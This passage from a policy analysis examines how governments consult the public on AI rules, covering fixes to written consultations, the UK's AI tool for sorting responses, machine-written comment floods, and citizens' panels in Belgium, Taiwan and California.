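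Opponents could also make their case after the proposal came out. The EU's data protection authorities warned that later dates could affect fundamental rights, while industry pressed for even later dates. Lawmakers kept the latest dates that the Commission had offered. The Delors Centre cites research by Corporate Europe Observatory on how closely the digital proposals match large technology companies' lobbying positions. But so many others also wanted the delay that the match is weak evidence of whose request led to it.

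Extra weeks alone would not have brought in different respondents either. On the day it proposed the law, the Commission opened a second call for evidence, on the combined effect of its digital rules, and left it open for almost four months. IAPP (2026) reports that this call drew slightly under 200 submissions, more than 60% of them from industry. That is fewer submissions than the first call received in a quarter of the time, with about the same share from business. The comparison is loose, because the second call covered a more general subject and many organisations had just answered the first.

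A consultation on the draft might have changed the smaller amendments. One of these would end the duty to register systems in the database when their providers judge them not to be high-risk. The Commission calculated that this would save about €100 for each of 1,485 companies, or €148,500 a year across the EU. Civil society organisations strongly opposed the change, and the data protection authorities recommended keeping the duty so that companies remained accountable. The Delors Centre points out that regulators might spend more on finding these systems than companies would save. No deadline required the Commission to settle this in November 2025, and it could have asked people who rely on the database what they would lose.

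## Proposed repairs to written consultations

Campaigners, auditors and the European Ombudsman have proposed repairs for nearly every fault in the five AI consultations. Most would cost little compared with the policies at stake, but few are supported by evidence, because governments seldom try a repair on half of a consultation and compare the results with the other half.

### More time and earlier notice

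The most common request is for a longer deadline, which affects who can answer and how much they can say. The groups that boycotted Canada's survey wanted three more months, and the Ombudsman wants minimum standards for urgent consultations. The one direct test, by Beyers and Arras, found no link between a consultation's length and its mix of participants. Extending a deadline also causes delay, which would have been serious for the EU's high-risk rules but trivial in Canada, where the strategy came out seven months after the survey closed.

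Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) later invited comments from 23 July to 23 September, twice as long as the "national sprint" allowed. The department also published a discussion paper and accepted comments by email. A broader turnout would be weak evidence that the longer deadline helped, however, because the subject is narrower and the two months fell mostly in summer.

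Officials can also give notice before the consultation opens. The European Court of Auditors found that when the European Commission published an outline of an initiative before consulting on it, the outline came out half a year ahead on average. A small group can use that time to collect evidence and find partners, and giving notice takes officials almost no effort. Outlines work less well as a first round of comments. The one for the farm policy consultation drew 10 comments, compared with 63,000 responses to the questionnaire.

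The Ombudsman also favours letting people comment again after officials have a preferred option. People could then respond to what the government intends to do, but small groups would have to find time for two rounds. A short first round and a longer second one would probably suit these groups best.

### Questions that take every answer

Better questions change what respondents can say but do little to change who responds. The auditors recommended general questions for the public and specific ones for specialists. Critics of the Digital Fairness Act form wanted a text box for people who opposed new rules. Both changes are easy to make. Officials could also first test a form on thirty people, including some who dislike the policy, and note where they get stuck or tick an option they don't agree with.

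The evidence that wording matters comes from opinion polls, so the size of the effect in consultations is unknown. Pre-testing takes a week or two. An open field under every answer takes more work because someone has to read the responses, and the British government needed about eighty officials to read those on copyright. Still, ministers got useful arguments against the opt-out from those responses.

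### Invitation lists with published criteria

Transparency International EU wants rules on transparency and balance for targeted consultations. Officials would publish the categories of participants they want to hear from, the number of places for each, and their reasons for turning applicants down. The best evidence that the choice of participants matters is the EU's insurance law, where businesses made up a far smaller share of the expert group than of the open consultation.

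The Commission already tells staff to map stakeholders before they consult. The auditors found such a map in 18 of the 26 consultations they examined, while three had no information on stakeholders. But under the guidelines, staff rank stakeholders by their interest in a policy and their influence, so an official following this literally will put the already influential first. Ranking stakeholders by how much the policy could harm them would produce a different order.

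Publishing the criteria for choosing advisers costs little money, but it exposes ministers to argument about their choices. Canada's government has already faced such argument twice, including over the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which it launched on 2 October 2026 to advise on its strategy. An open letter that month, AI by All's *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, classified the members by sector and found no seats clearly designated for civil society, labour or Indigenous peoples. That doesn't prove the council lacks knowledge of these groups, since a member from a university may know a great deal about labour. If the government had published its criteria, critics could have disputed those instead of sorting the members themselves.

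### Paying small groups and finding people who are affected

Small groups lack time above all, and payment can give them more of it. Regulators outside AI already arrange payment for some participants. Canada's telecommunications regulator can order phone companies to cover the costs of groups that represent subscribers, and California's utilities regulator compensates consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions. These schemes are precedents, but they apply to formal proceedings with a few dozen parties, so they don't show that payment would broaden an online consultation.

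Paying small groups to respond would cost a modest amount. In the invented example of the 160 small groups, each needed 40 hours to answer. At an assumed €40 an hour, paying all of them would cost €256,000, or €64,000 with a short form that takes 10 hours. Choosing whom to pay is harder. If officials choose in advance, they create another invitation list, and groups may soften their criticism to stay on it. If officials pay afterwards, as California does, a group with no savings can't afford to start.

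Outreach is meant to reach people who have no group to represent them. In the auditors' sample, the ten consultations with the most replies had all been publicised through a variety of channels, but so had two others that drew only 24 and 17. Officials may also advertise a subject more widely because it is already popular, so the association is weak evidence that publicity increases responses.

Interested organisations did the outreach for the British copyright consultation at no cost to the government, but they reached people with a stake in creative work. No comparable organisation speaks for job applicants rejected by software. A government could ask organisations that deal with these applicants, such as job centres and advice charities, to put the consultation's questions to them. Britain's Independent Water Commission accepted something similar in its review of the water industry. It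 considered the results of two surveys by campaign groups, including one by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, where their questions matched its own, although a drawback of this approach is that campaigners word their own surveys.

### Publishing the responses and replying to them

Publishing every response lets outsiders check the official summary, though it doesn't help people who never answered. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) did such a check in Canada. It compared 5,253 sets of English-language answers on two themes, education and public trust, with the six official sentences that summarised each theme. Software scored how close in meaning each respondent's text was to the nearest sentence. Mahajan counted respondents as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average.

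By that measure, the summaries excluded 17% of respondents on education and 15% on trust. These totals mean little, because about 16% of people fall that far below the average in any bell-shaped distribution. But exclusion varied widely between groups. On trust, the summaries excluded 88% of a cluster of respondents who distrusted the technology and its oversight. On education, they excluded 79% of those who criticised educational technology and nobody in the cluster on workforce skills.

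Mahajan also found that six randomly chosen respondents would have represented the rest 8% to 9% better than the official sentences did. Some of that gap may come from style, since respondents write more like one another than like officials, and an answer's length and tone affected its score. The software can't distinguish an angry answer that officials ignored from one they put into polite words. The texts are available, so reading a few hundred of the low-scoring answers beside the summary could settle that.

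The main drawback of publishing responses is the loss of privacy. People describe their health or their employer, so officials must remove such details or warn respondents. Canada's new consultation warns that comments may appear online. Some people will say less as a result, so officials should let individuals withhold their names.

Replying to submissions takes more work than publishing them. Officials would list the main requests, say whether the government accepted each one and give a reason. The auditors recommended timely feedback of this kind after respondents to their survey complained that they couldn't see what consultations were for. One wrote that ordinary people do not believe "that their contribution will even be read". American agencies have to answer significant comments when they issue a final rule, and a court can strike down the rule if they don't. This duty is one reason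 American rules take years, and lawyers write many of the replies. A government could avoid most of the delay by publishing a table of twenty requests with a sentence on each.

A reply commits officials to a stated reason that others can check, though it doesn't prove that anyone listened, because officials can invent reasons after deciding. Replies would also make some omissions harder. Scassa pointed out that Canada's official summary did not mention the controversy over the consultation itself. A list of rejected requests would have had to include the boycotters' three demands.

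### The People's Consultation on AI

Canada's boycotters tried several of these repairs themselves. They opened the People's Consultation on AI on 21 January 2026 and later extended its deadline from 15 March to 23 March, which gave people two months to take part. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026) describes three ways to participate: a basic submission, an advanced one for people with expertise, and small local gatherings, with a guide from the organisers. The organisers also put the submissions online.

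Telecommunities Canada's *Submission to People's Consultation on AI* (2026) reprints the consultation's suggested questions. The first were about how others had used AI "on you, your colleagues, or your community" and whether respondents avoided AI. The government's survey had no similar questions, and a job applicant or a patient could answer these without knowing any policy. Later questions covered key concerns, urgent problems, worthwhile uses "if any", and whether to ban AI entirely and, if so, why.

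That last question has the same flaw as the Commission's form on digital fairness, since it asks for reasons only from people who want a change. The organisers also announced what amounts to a preferred option on the first day. The full heading of their launch statement, ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026), ends with "Government Regulation of AI Needed", and the statement said the submissions would support a response to "the threats posed by AI".

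The organisers' networks also affected who took part. The project grew out of the protest letter, which Mckelvey's *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI* (2025) had asked members of an academic mailing list to sign. On launch day, the organisers wrote to the signatories, asked them to tell their own networks and supplied posts to share, one of which said the government was "only listening to industry voices". Carson (2026), in *People's Consultation on AI*, notes that open consultations built on networks can struggle to be representative. Carson wrote this while submissions were still open and was about to run a workshop for the consultation.

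Some sceptics of the campaign took part anyway. Telecommunities Canada, which promotes community computer networks, had declined to sign the letter because its wording seemed to rule out benefits from AI, according to an email to the group's advisers (Marita, 2026). The group's members then wrote in the People's Consultation that AI had proved invaluable in science and that banning it "has never been an option". So the slant did not stop participants from dissenting, and it probably had more influence on who took part.

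The organisers received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Twelve were write-ups of group discussions, so more than 65 people took part. The protest letter had 275 signatories by then, so at least 210 sent nothing under their own name. People had twice as long to respond as in the government's survey, which drew more than 11,300 participants. The organisers were at a disadvantage because they could not promise that any minister would read the results, but the comparison does show that more time and friendlier questions don't bring in large numbers by themselves.

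The organisers received specific proposals. For example, the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for compulsory human rights assessments of public sector AI, and one discussion group suggested taxing companies that gain from adopting AI. On 30 March the organisers sent everything to the prime minister and two other ministers. In their covering email, which Marita forwarded, they said that these people had not answered the official survey, partly in protest and partly because they lacked the capacity.

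Nobody has shown that the submissions had any effect. They arrived two months after the government published its own summary and nine weeks before it published the strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites the official consultation and describes its approach as the one "Canadians told us they wanted". Geist (2026) observed in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the strategy contains no plan for AI-specific regulation, although the organisers had called for regulation from the start. Criticism of the sprint may have influenced the longer consultation on transparency that followed in July, but the government hasn't said so.

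The People's Consultation is a weaker measure of what Canadians think than the survey it replaced, but it is useful as a joint submission from a coalition because it records experiences that officials had not asked about. The word "People's" overstates how representative it is, as "national" did for the sprint.

### Writing a fair summary

A summary should say how many responses came from each category and how many people or organisations answered each question. It should also show the results with and without responses from comment campaigns. The Commission did much of this for the Digital Fairness Act.

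Officials need to assess arguments separately from the number of responses, because repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. They can list each distinct argument in its strongest form, say what kind of respondent made it, and answer it. The Consultation Institute says that in Britain, a large number of responses doesn't by itself satisfy the legal duty to consider them conscientiously, which depends on whose views officials actually considered.

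Some people would go further and weight the responses, so that a large category of respondents can't outweigh a small one just by its numbers. For example, suppose a government asks whether outside auditors should have to test AI hiring software and gets 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

| Category (invented) | Responses | In favour | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies | 600 | 120 | 20% |
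| Employers | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Job applicants | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Trade unions | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 365 | 36.5% |

If every response counts equally, nearly two thirds of respondents oppose audits. If each category counts equally, average support is 57.5% (the mean of 20%, 40%, 80% and 90%), and the reported result becomes majority support. But if an official then splits software companies into developers and resellers, and employers into large and small, there are six categories and average support falls to 48%, short of a majority, even though no one has changed their answer.

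Pollsters also weight their samples, but they do it to match a census. A consultation has no census of stakeholders, so the weights are a political choice, even if officials fix the categories in advance. The table is less misleading than either headline percentage because it shows that the companies selling the software mostly oppose audits, while the people it assesses mostly want them. A minister needs to know about that split, which no single percentage can show.

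### Letting software sort the answers

Reading thousands of open answers is expensive, and governments have started using language models to do it. According to Mahajan, Canada's department did so for the sprint, with people checking at several stages. The most thoroughly documented tool is Consult, built by the Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the UK government. Consult generates a list of themes from the answers to a question, and officials edit the list. A language model then labels each answer with one or more of these themes.

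The testers asked officials to check the model's labels and measured the match with an F1 score, which runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The score is twice the number of shared labels divided by the total number of labels the model and the reviewer assigned. If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 4/5 = 0.8. The testers then averaged the scores.

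*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live test, which used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the largest test, which used a consultation on disability benefits and involved 125 reviewers. The figures for a review of the water industry come from a government announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

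| Consultation | Size | Consult against a reviewer (F1) | Two reviewers against each other (F1) | Answers whose labels reviewers left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | About 2,000 responses | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test | 60% |
| Water industry | Over 50,000 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | Not given |
| Disability benefits | 70,738 answers checked once, 17,000 checked twice | 0.816 | 0.710 | 73% |

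Reviewers changed the labels on 40% of the answers in Scotland and 27% in the benefits test. People disagree about themes, so an error rate of zero isn't possible. The government's main claim is that Consult's labels match a person's more closely than two people's labels match each other.

The method used in the benefits test favoured that result, because both reviewers saw Consult's labels and corrected them. If each reviewer keeps most of the labels and changes a different few, each will agree with Consult more than with the other reviewer, regardless of who is right. A tired reviewer who accepts every label also counts as agreeing perfectly with Consult. The fix is to have people label the answers without seeing the tool's labels. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, did this, in addition to a live trial, when they tested a similar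 tool. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, published in December 2025, concludes that the tool is accurate.

Consult was worst at noticing answers that didn't fit its list of themes. A fixed list is most likely to miss a new argument made by one respondent. In Scotland, Consult marked 47 answers as belonging to a theme outside the list, while the reviewers marked 793. The reviewers added this label to 14% of responses, though some of those additions were mistakes or a way of recording a negative tone. In the benefits test, after officials had worked on the themes, reviewers added it to 4.5%.

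On one Scottish question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277, while the reviewers ranked B first with 329 and A second with 250. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from each count. The testers argued that the errors hardly matter because the ranking of themes barely changed, but the benefits test's ranking check excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, which is where minority arguments are.

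It also matters whose responses the errors affect. The benefits test found no difference in accuracy between disabled and other respondents. According to Computer Weekly, the transport tool's developers warn that models may do worse on poor English or slang. For its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, the charity Nesta asked 144 people, in 18 small groups, to discuss Consult. Most thought human checks were crucial, and they wanted more of them on sensitive or local issues.

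Sorting the water responses with AI saved time and money. It took two hours and £240, plus 22 hours of expert checking. In the benefits test, the median check took 19 seconds, and at that speed 22 hours would cover only about 4,000 answers. The water team also read the responses from stakeholders by hand. That is sensible, but it could mean that staff read all the responses from organisations and only a sample of those from individuals. The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a government that used AI to help summarise responses on high-risk AI while staff read every one. Britain plans to offer Consult across government in 2027, according to its web page *Consult* (2026).

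### Duplicated and machine-written comments

Britain counted every template letter in a comment campaign, and the Commission left a campaign out of its percentages. Reporting a campaign as one argument, along with the number of people who sent it, would be fairer than either method, but it would not show whether the senders were real. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments submitted in 2017 on an American internet rule were fake, many of them filed in the names of real people without their knowledge.

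Those fakes were often easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a model far weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments on a health insurance plan in Idaho. He sent them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments on the plan, and then told officials and withdrew them. People he asked to tell the model's comments from human ones did no better than chance.

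Software that claims to detect AI writing is a poor remedy. A Stanford team found in 2023 that the detectors of the time wrongly flagged most of a set of essays by people who had learned English as a second language. Even an accurate detector would flag legitimate responses, such as one that a translators' association drafts with a chatbot to convey its members' real complaint. The chatbot may cut the association's work from 40 hours to ten, and chatbots may turn out to be the cheapest way to help small groups respond.

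Officials can instead check that respondents exist, by confirming email addresses or contacting a random sample after the deadline. This takes a few days and may deter people who have reason to stay anonymous. Officials can also make flooding less effective by including arguments in the summary however rarely they appear. If 60 of 1,000 genuine responses raise an argument, its share is 6%. Adding 500 machine-written comments about something else would lower that share to 4%, below the cut-off that the Consult testers used for their ranking.

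## Citizens' panels and online deliberation on AI

Governments can also avoid flooded or lopsided consultations by inviting people at random. A citizens' panel is a group chosen by lottery, usually balanced to resemble the population, that studies a question and makes recommendations. Random selection can reach people who have no lobby, such as job applicants rejected by software, and it prevents anyone from swamping the consultation with machine-written comments. Belgium and Taiwan tried this approach for consultations on AI in spring 2024.

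### How Belgium chose sixty people

Belgium chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, in the first half of 2024, and its foreign ministry held a panel on the future of AI in Europe. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the Belgian Presidency's official report, describes each step of the panel.

The organisers drew 16,200 names at random from a commercial database holding the addresses of three million residents, about a quarter of the population. They contacted people by post so that those who are not online could take part, and distributed the letters across provinces in proportion to population. Half the letters went to people in less favourable economic circumstances, who volunteer for panels less often. The organisers also sent extra letters to people aged 16 to 25.

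Of those invited, 1,170 (7.2%) signed up. The organisers then drew 60 of these volunteers in a second lottery, with targets for characteristics including region, language, age, sex and education. Each participant received €320 for six days' work, along with meals and, where needed, childcare or a hotel. All 60 came to the first session, and three dropped out later. The fees therefore cost at most €19,200, a small part of a budget that also covered interpreters, facilitators and venues. Belgium does not seem to have published the total budget.

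The panel met for three weekends. On the first, members tried 15 AI applications, questioned experts and chose their own themes. On the second, they discussed in small groups what they wanted and did not want from AI in areas such as work, health and defence. On the third, experts commented on the drafts, and members voted on nine messages to the Belgian government and the EU. All nine passed with few abstentions or votes against.

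### Where selection returns

Panels also have a self-selection problem, because most people ignore the invitation. Suppose 10,000 people receive a letter, and half of them distrust the government. If 2% of the distrustful half and 12% of the others sign up, the organisers have 700 volunteers, a response rate of 7%, much like Belgium's. Only 100 of the 700, or 14%, are distrustful. Balancing the panel by age and region will not correct this, so a panel of 60 will include about nine distrustful people instead of 30.

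Belgium's volunteers seem to have been unusually interested in AI. At the start of the first weekend, members rated their interest in it at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and their agreement that it has many useful applications at 4.9. Nobody asked the 15,000 people who had not replied the same questions, so there is no comparison for these scores. Despite the extra letters, 10 of the 60 members had no more than lower secondary education, against a target of about 13.

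Taiwan's response rate was lower still. On 23 March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", which roughly means keeping false and faked material from misleading people. The assembly used deliberative polling, in which participants answer the same questionnaire before and after a discussion. The figures come from the ministry's *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*.

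| | Belgium | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 16,200 letters | 200,000 text messages |
| Replies | 1,170 (7.2%) | 1,760 (0.9%) |
| Participants | 60 | 447 |
| Time spent | Six days | One afternoon |
| Result | Nine written messages | Opinions before and after |

Among the 436 people who completed both of Taiwan's questionnaires, 88% had a college degree or higher. The organisers aimed for about 54% to need a computer or the internet at work, matching the national figure for employees, but 93% did. They weighted the results by age, sex and region, but not by education. The ministry also recruited people from the digital industry separately, and 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of digital workers.

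Organisers also choose which experts a panel hears. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), Petit and Oleart observed all three weekends of the Belgian panel. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and Petit and Oleart noted that trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. They also report that the organisers worried about how critical of AI the members were in the early sessions, and changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

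Panel members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 over the three weekends, and their agreement that AI threatens jobs fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers took this as confirmation that panels transform people's attitudes. But if they replaced some of the experts because they thought members were too negative, the rise in trust may partly reflect that choice.

The question organisers ask can narrow a panel's work before it begins. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 randomly selected citizens what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", which assumes that someone should develop them. The Belgian panel's questions, about how AI should develop in Europe and what European players should focus on, had a similar slant to Canada's survey. But the Belgian organisers let members choose the themes within those questions, which respondents to a written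 consultation can rarely do.

Facilitators decide who speaks and for how long. Petit and Oleart report that after a presentation on military AI, a Belgian panel member pointed out that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza. A moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else, though the expert later touched on the subject briefly. Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking small groups, and their paper is openly critical of EU panels. Still, people responding to a written consultation can't be interrupted.

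### Advice on a law already agreed

The Belgian panel's sharpest criticism concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. Members were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk, and wanted them classed as high risk. They also wanted the EU to assess the environmental effects of AI uses and penalise suppliers of those that failed the assessment.

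The panel's advice on deepfakes came too late to shape the AI Act, which negotiators for the EU's institutions had agreed on 9 December 2023, eleven weeks before the panel first met. In a press text published by Press Club Brussels, the organisers acknowledged "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the Act. When the Act came into force in August 2024, it required people to disclose deepfakes but did not class them as high risk.

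Belgium intended the panel to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, a short statement of priorities that national leaders adopted on 27 June 2024. The organisers presented the results to politicians and companies on 25 May, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), and Belgium's Council presidency ended five weeks later. At the last session, an official promised only to pass the work on to politicians. In their report, the members asked for follow-up and wrote that the job was "not finished". Petit and Oleart conclude that the organisers never designed the panel to serve a concrete policy aim, and describe no decision that it changed.

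They go further and call the exercise "citizenwashing", saying officials used citizens to lend legitimacy to policies that already suited large technology companies. The report of the sixty-member panel gives this some support. Members wanted more investment in European AI and, to protect business growth, proposed taxing only the profits from using AI. But they also suggested a robot tax, raised the idea of a universal basic income and proposed requiring artists' permission before AI uses their work. Large technology companies had little reason to want these measures. There is stronger evidence that officials did little with the advice than that they controlled it.

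The Commission used its virtual worlds panel more selectively. It published a strategy on the subject in July 2023, three months after the panel's last session. According to Petit and Oleart, the Commission mostly kept the panel's 23 recommendations separate from its own text and cited them where they supported its arguments.

### Taiwan's assembly and the fraud law

Taiwan is the most hopeful example that advocates of panels cite. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has said that more than 85% of a citizens' assembly there were happy with a set of proposals on deceptive online advertising and that the rest could live with them. Tang also says the proposals became law within two months and that deepfake investment scams later fell by more than 94%.

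The ministry's own report instead lists separate proposals, with the level of support for each, and mentions no vote on a package.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Large fines for platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
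| Suspension of AI systems that break the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms must disclose their content algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The assembly was supposed to weigh self-regulation by platforms against government oversight. But the questionnaire asked about each one separately, so people could agree with both, and at least 71% must have done so. The ministry's summary of the findings reports that 85% wanted platforms to take primary responsibility, and gives the slightly larger figure for the government only in a list further down. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024), a published case summary, gives only the figure for platforms. Although the participants were randomly selected, both summaries emphasized their support for platform responsibility over their support for government responsibility.

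The most interesting result is the 27.5-point drop in support for disclosing algorithms. Before the discussion, that proposal was about as popular as the others. A few hours of reading, argument and expert answers cut its support by a third, though the ministry does not say which argument caused the drop.

The timing suggests that the assembly played a smaller role than Tang implies. The government already had an anti-fraud task force in the spring of 2023, and financial regulators were arranging with Google and Meta to remove scam advertisements, according to a contributor to Taipei Times (2023). Four days after the assembly, Tang was already telling students that advertisers would have to use digital signatures, which prove who placed an advertisement (SayIt's *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* (2024)). The Cabinet approved the anti-fraud package on 9 May, according to Focus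 Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), and the legislature passed the main law on 12 July, sixteen weeks after the assembly. The "two months" fits a separate law on electronic signatures, which Tang dates to May.

The ministry claimed only that the assembly's views matched the draft law, which required advertisers to disclose deepfakes. Strong public support probably helped the bill, which imposed heavy duties on foreign platforms, and may have sped up its passage. The idea probably did not come from the assembly. It is also hard to tell what caused the fall in scams, because the government changed several rules at once.

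In April Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss what the citizens had said. The companies gave their views last, as they did in the drafting of the EU's code of practice. But the ministry published a transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, whereas the European workshops took place under the Chatham House rule.

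### Mapping opinions online

Panels are small because discussion takes time. Opinion mapping lets thousands of people take part by replacing discussion with votes. In Polis, the best-known tool, participants see one short statement at a time, written by the organisers or another participant, and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add their own statements, but they cannot reply to one another, which removes most of the incentive to be rude.

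The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group supports. One way to score a statement is to multiply together the shares of each group that agree with it, so that strong support from one group cannot make up for rejection by another. Here is an invented example with 1,000 participants.

| Statement | Group A (700 people) | Group B (300 people) | Everyone | Score |
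|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies should pay for the works they train on | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| Political adverts made with AI should carry a label | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

Payment ranks first by headcount, but labelling ranks first by score. If a campaign brought in 3,000 more people who vote like group A, overall support for payment would rise to 89%, but its score would stay at 0.19 as long as the groups stayed the same. This makes opinion mapping harder to flood than an ordinary consultation, though a large enough campaign might lead the software to draw the groups differently.

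Opinion mapping also tends to favour vague statements, because it rewards agreement and the statements that everyone supports are often vague. Most participants see only a fraction of the statements. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38 votes each. The results therefore depend partly on the order in which the software shows statements, and on which ones the organisers remove. Unless the organisers recruit a balanced sample, the participants are volunteers, as in any open consultation.

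Taiwan's best-known use of Polis was in vTaiwan, a process for drafting rules on disputed subjects such as Uber. The online vote came before face-to-face meetings. Longterm Wiki lists the four stages of the process as proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. The vote helped set the agenda for discussion, which is probably the better use for it.

### California's mixture

California combined an open questionnaire with a lottery in 2026. Its programme, Engaged California, asked residents from 7 May to 2 July how AI was affecting their work (Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work*, 2026), and 2,706 people took part. The state then held small group discussions, choosing participants by lottery from people who had joined the open phase and said they were interested (California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*). A draw like this can balance the groups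 by age or occupation, but it leaves out anyone who never heard of the questionnaire.

Governor Gavin Newsom announced the results on 13 October. The ideas with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI can be used safely (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)). The recommendations would "help guide" policy.

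By then Newsom had already made his main decisions of the year on AI at work. About two weeks earlier he had signed laws limiting how employers can use AI to dismiss or monitor workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The questionnaire had closed in July, so his officials may have read the answers before the announcement. But nobody has shown that the programme affected the laws, which unions had campaigned for.

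### Panels, polls and open consultations compared

No government seems to have asked both a randomly recruited panel and an open consultation the same questions about AI, so only loose comparisons are possible. California comes closest, but the announcement did not separate the small groups' views from the questionnaire responses.

Copyright was the subject of about 95% of the comments that individuals sent to the White House in early 2025. The Belgian panel also wanted artists to be paid and to have a say in how their work is used, but made this part of one of its nine messages, on learning to live with AI. People with a direct stake in one issue dominate an open consultation, while a panel covers more issues because its members have six days and a general question.

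The panel also combined regulatory requests from businesses and campaigners. Like many businesses, members asked for quicker decisions, more investment and computing infrastructure for start-ups. Like campaigners, they asked for labels, penalties and human oversight. In the EU's later call for evidence on simplifying its digital rules, most businesses wanted to postpone the high-risk rules and almost all the non-governmental organisations opposed this. Nobody asked the panel about a delay, so its position on that is unknown. Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, noted that many of the panel's messages resembled those of a British panel held in November 2023, which is some evidence that the results weren't due to chance in who took part.

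Opinion polls are a better guide than public comments to how widely people hold a view. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, weeks after the White House stopped taking comments, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Few of the individuals who wrote to the White House discussed safety, so officials counting only those comments could have concluded that the public cared little about it.

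Polls record what people think before they have heard the arguments. In Taiwan, algorithm disclosure had 83% support before an afternoon of discussion and less afterwards. Support for fines and suspensions fell only slightly, so public support for regulation is probably not just a product of ignorance. A government should use a poll to find out how many people hold a view, and add a panel if it also wants to know whether the view survives scrutiny.

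### Objections to panels

A panel of 60 people cannot statistically represent a country. Even with a perfect random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 for Taiwan's 436. A minority of 2% of the population would have a 30% chance of having nobody on the panel. Advocates reply that a panel's purpose is to produce reasoned advice, and that the nine messages, which came with reasons, do not need a margin of error. This is a fair answer as long as nobody presents the panel's votes as percentages of the public. The Belgian organisers warned that their survey figures applied only to the members.

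The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues, in Petit and Oleart's summary, that giving panels power asks everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose and cannot vote out. The usual reply is that panels only advise, and that the industry members of Canada's AI task force were not elected either. However, a panel that only advises is easy to ignore, as members of Belgium's panel found. A middle option is to let voters decide, as British Columbia did in 2005 when it held a referendum on its citizens' assembly's recommendation for electoral reform. The recommendation won 58% of the vote but needed 60%. A referendum would be a heavy procedure for a rule on labelling deepfakes.

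Critics also doubt that ordinary people know enough. One Belgian member abstained on a message because he felt he could contribute little to the debate, and the panel admitted that it had not reached a fully developed view on economics. The organisers had deliberately left out explanations of how the technology works. During the final session of the virtual worlds panel, someone asked for a definition of the metaverse.

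The deepfake recommendation shows the effect of this lack of expertise. The panel was worried about harms such as someone spreading a fake nude of a classmate. High-risk status under the AI Act would do little to stop this, because it mostly places duties on the companies that build AI systems. The members identified a real problem but picked the wrong legal tool, and lawyers can choose a better one if someone gives them the job. This division of work suggests that panels have a good deal to offer on how much risk the public should bear and who should pay for the harm, but little on how a developer should test a model for cyberattack skills.

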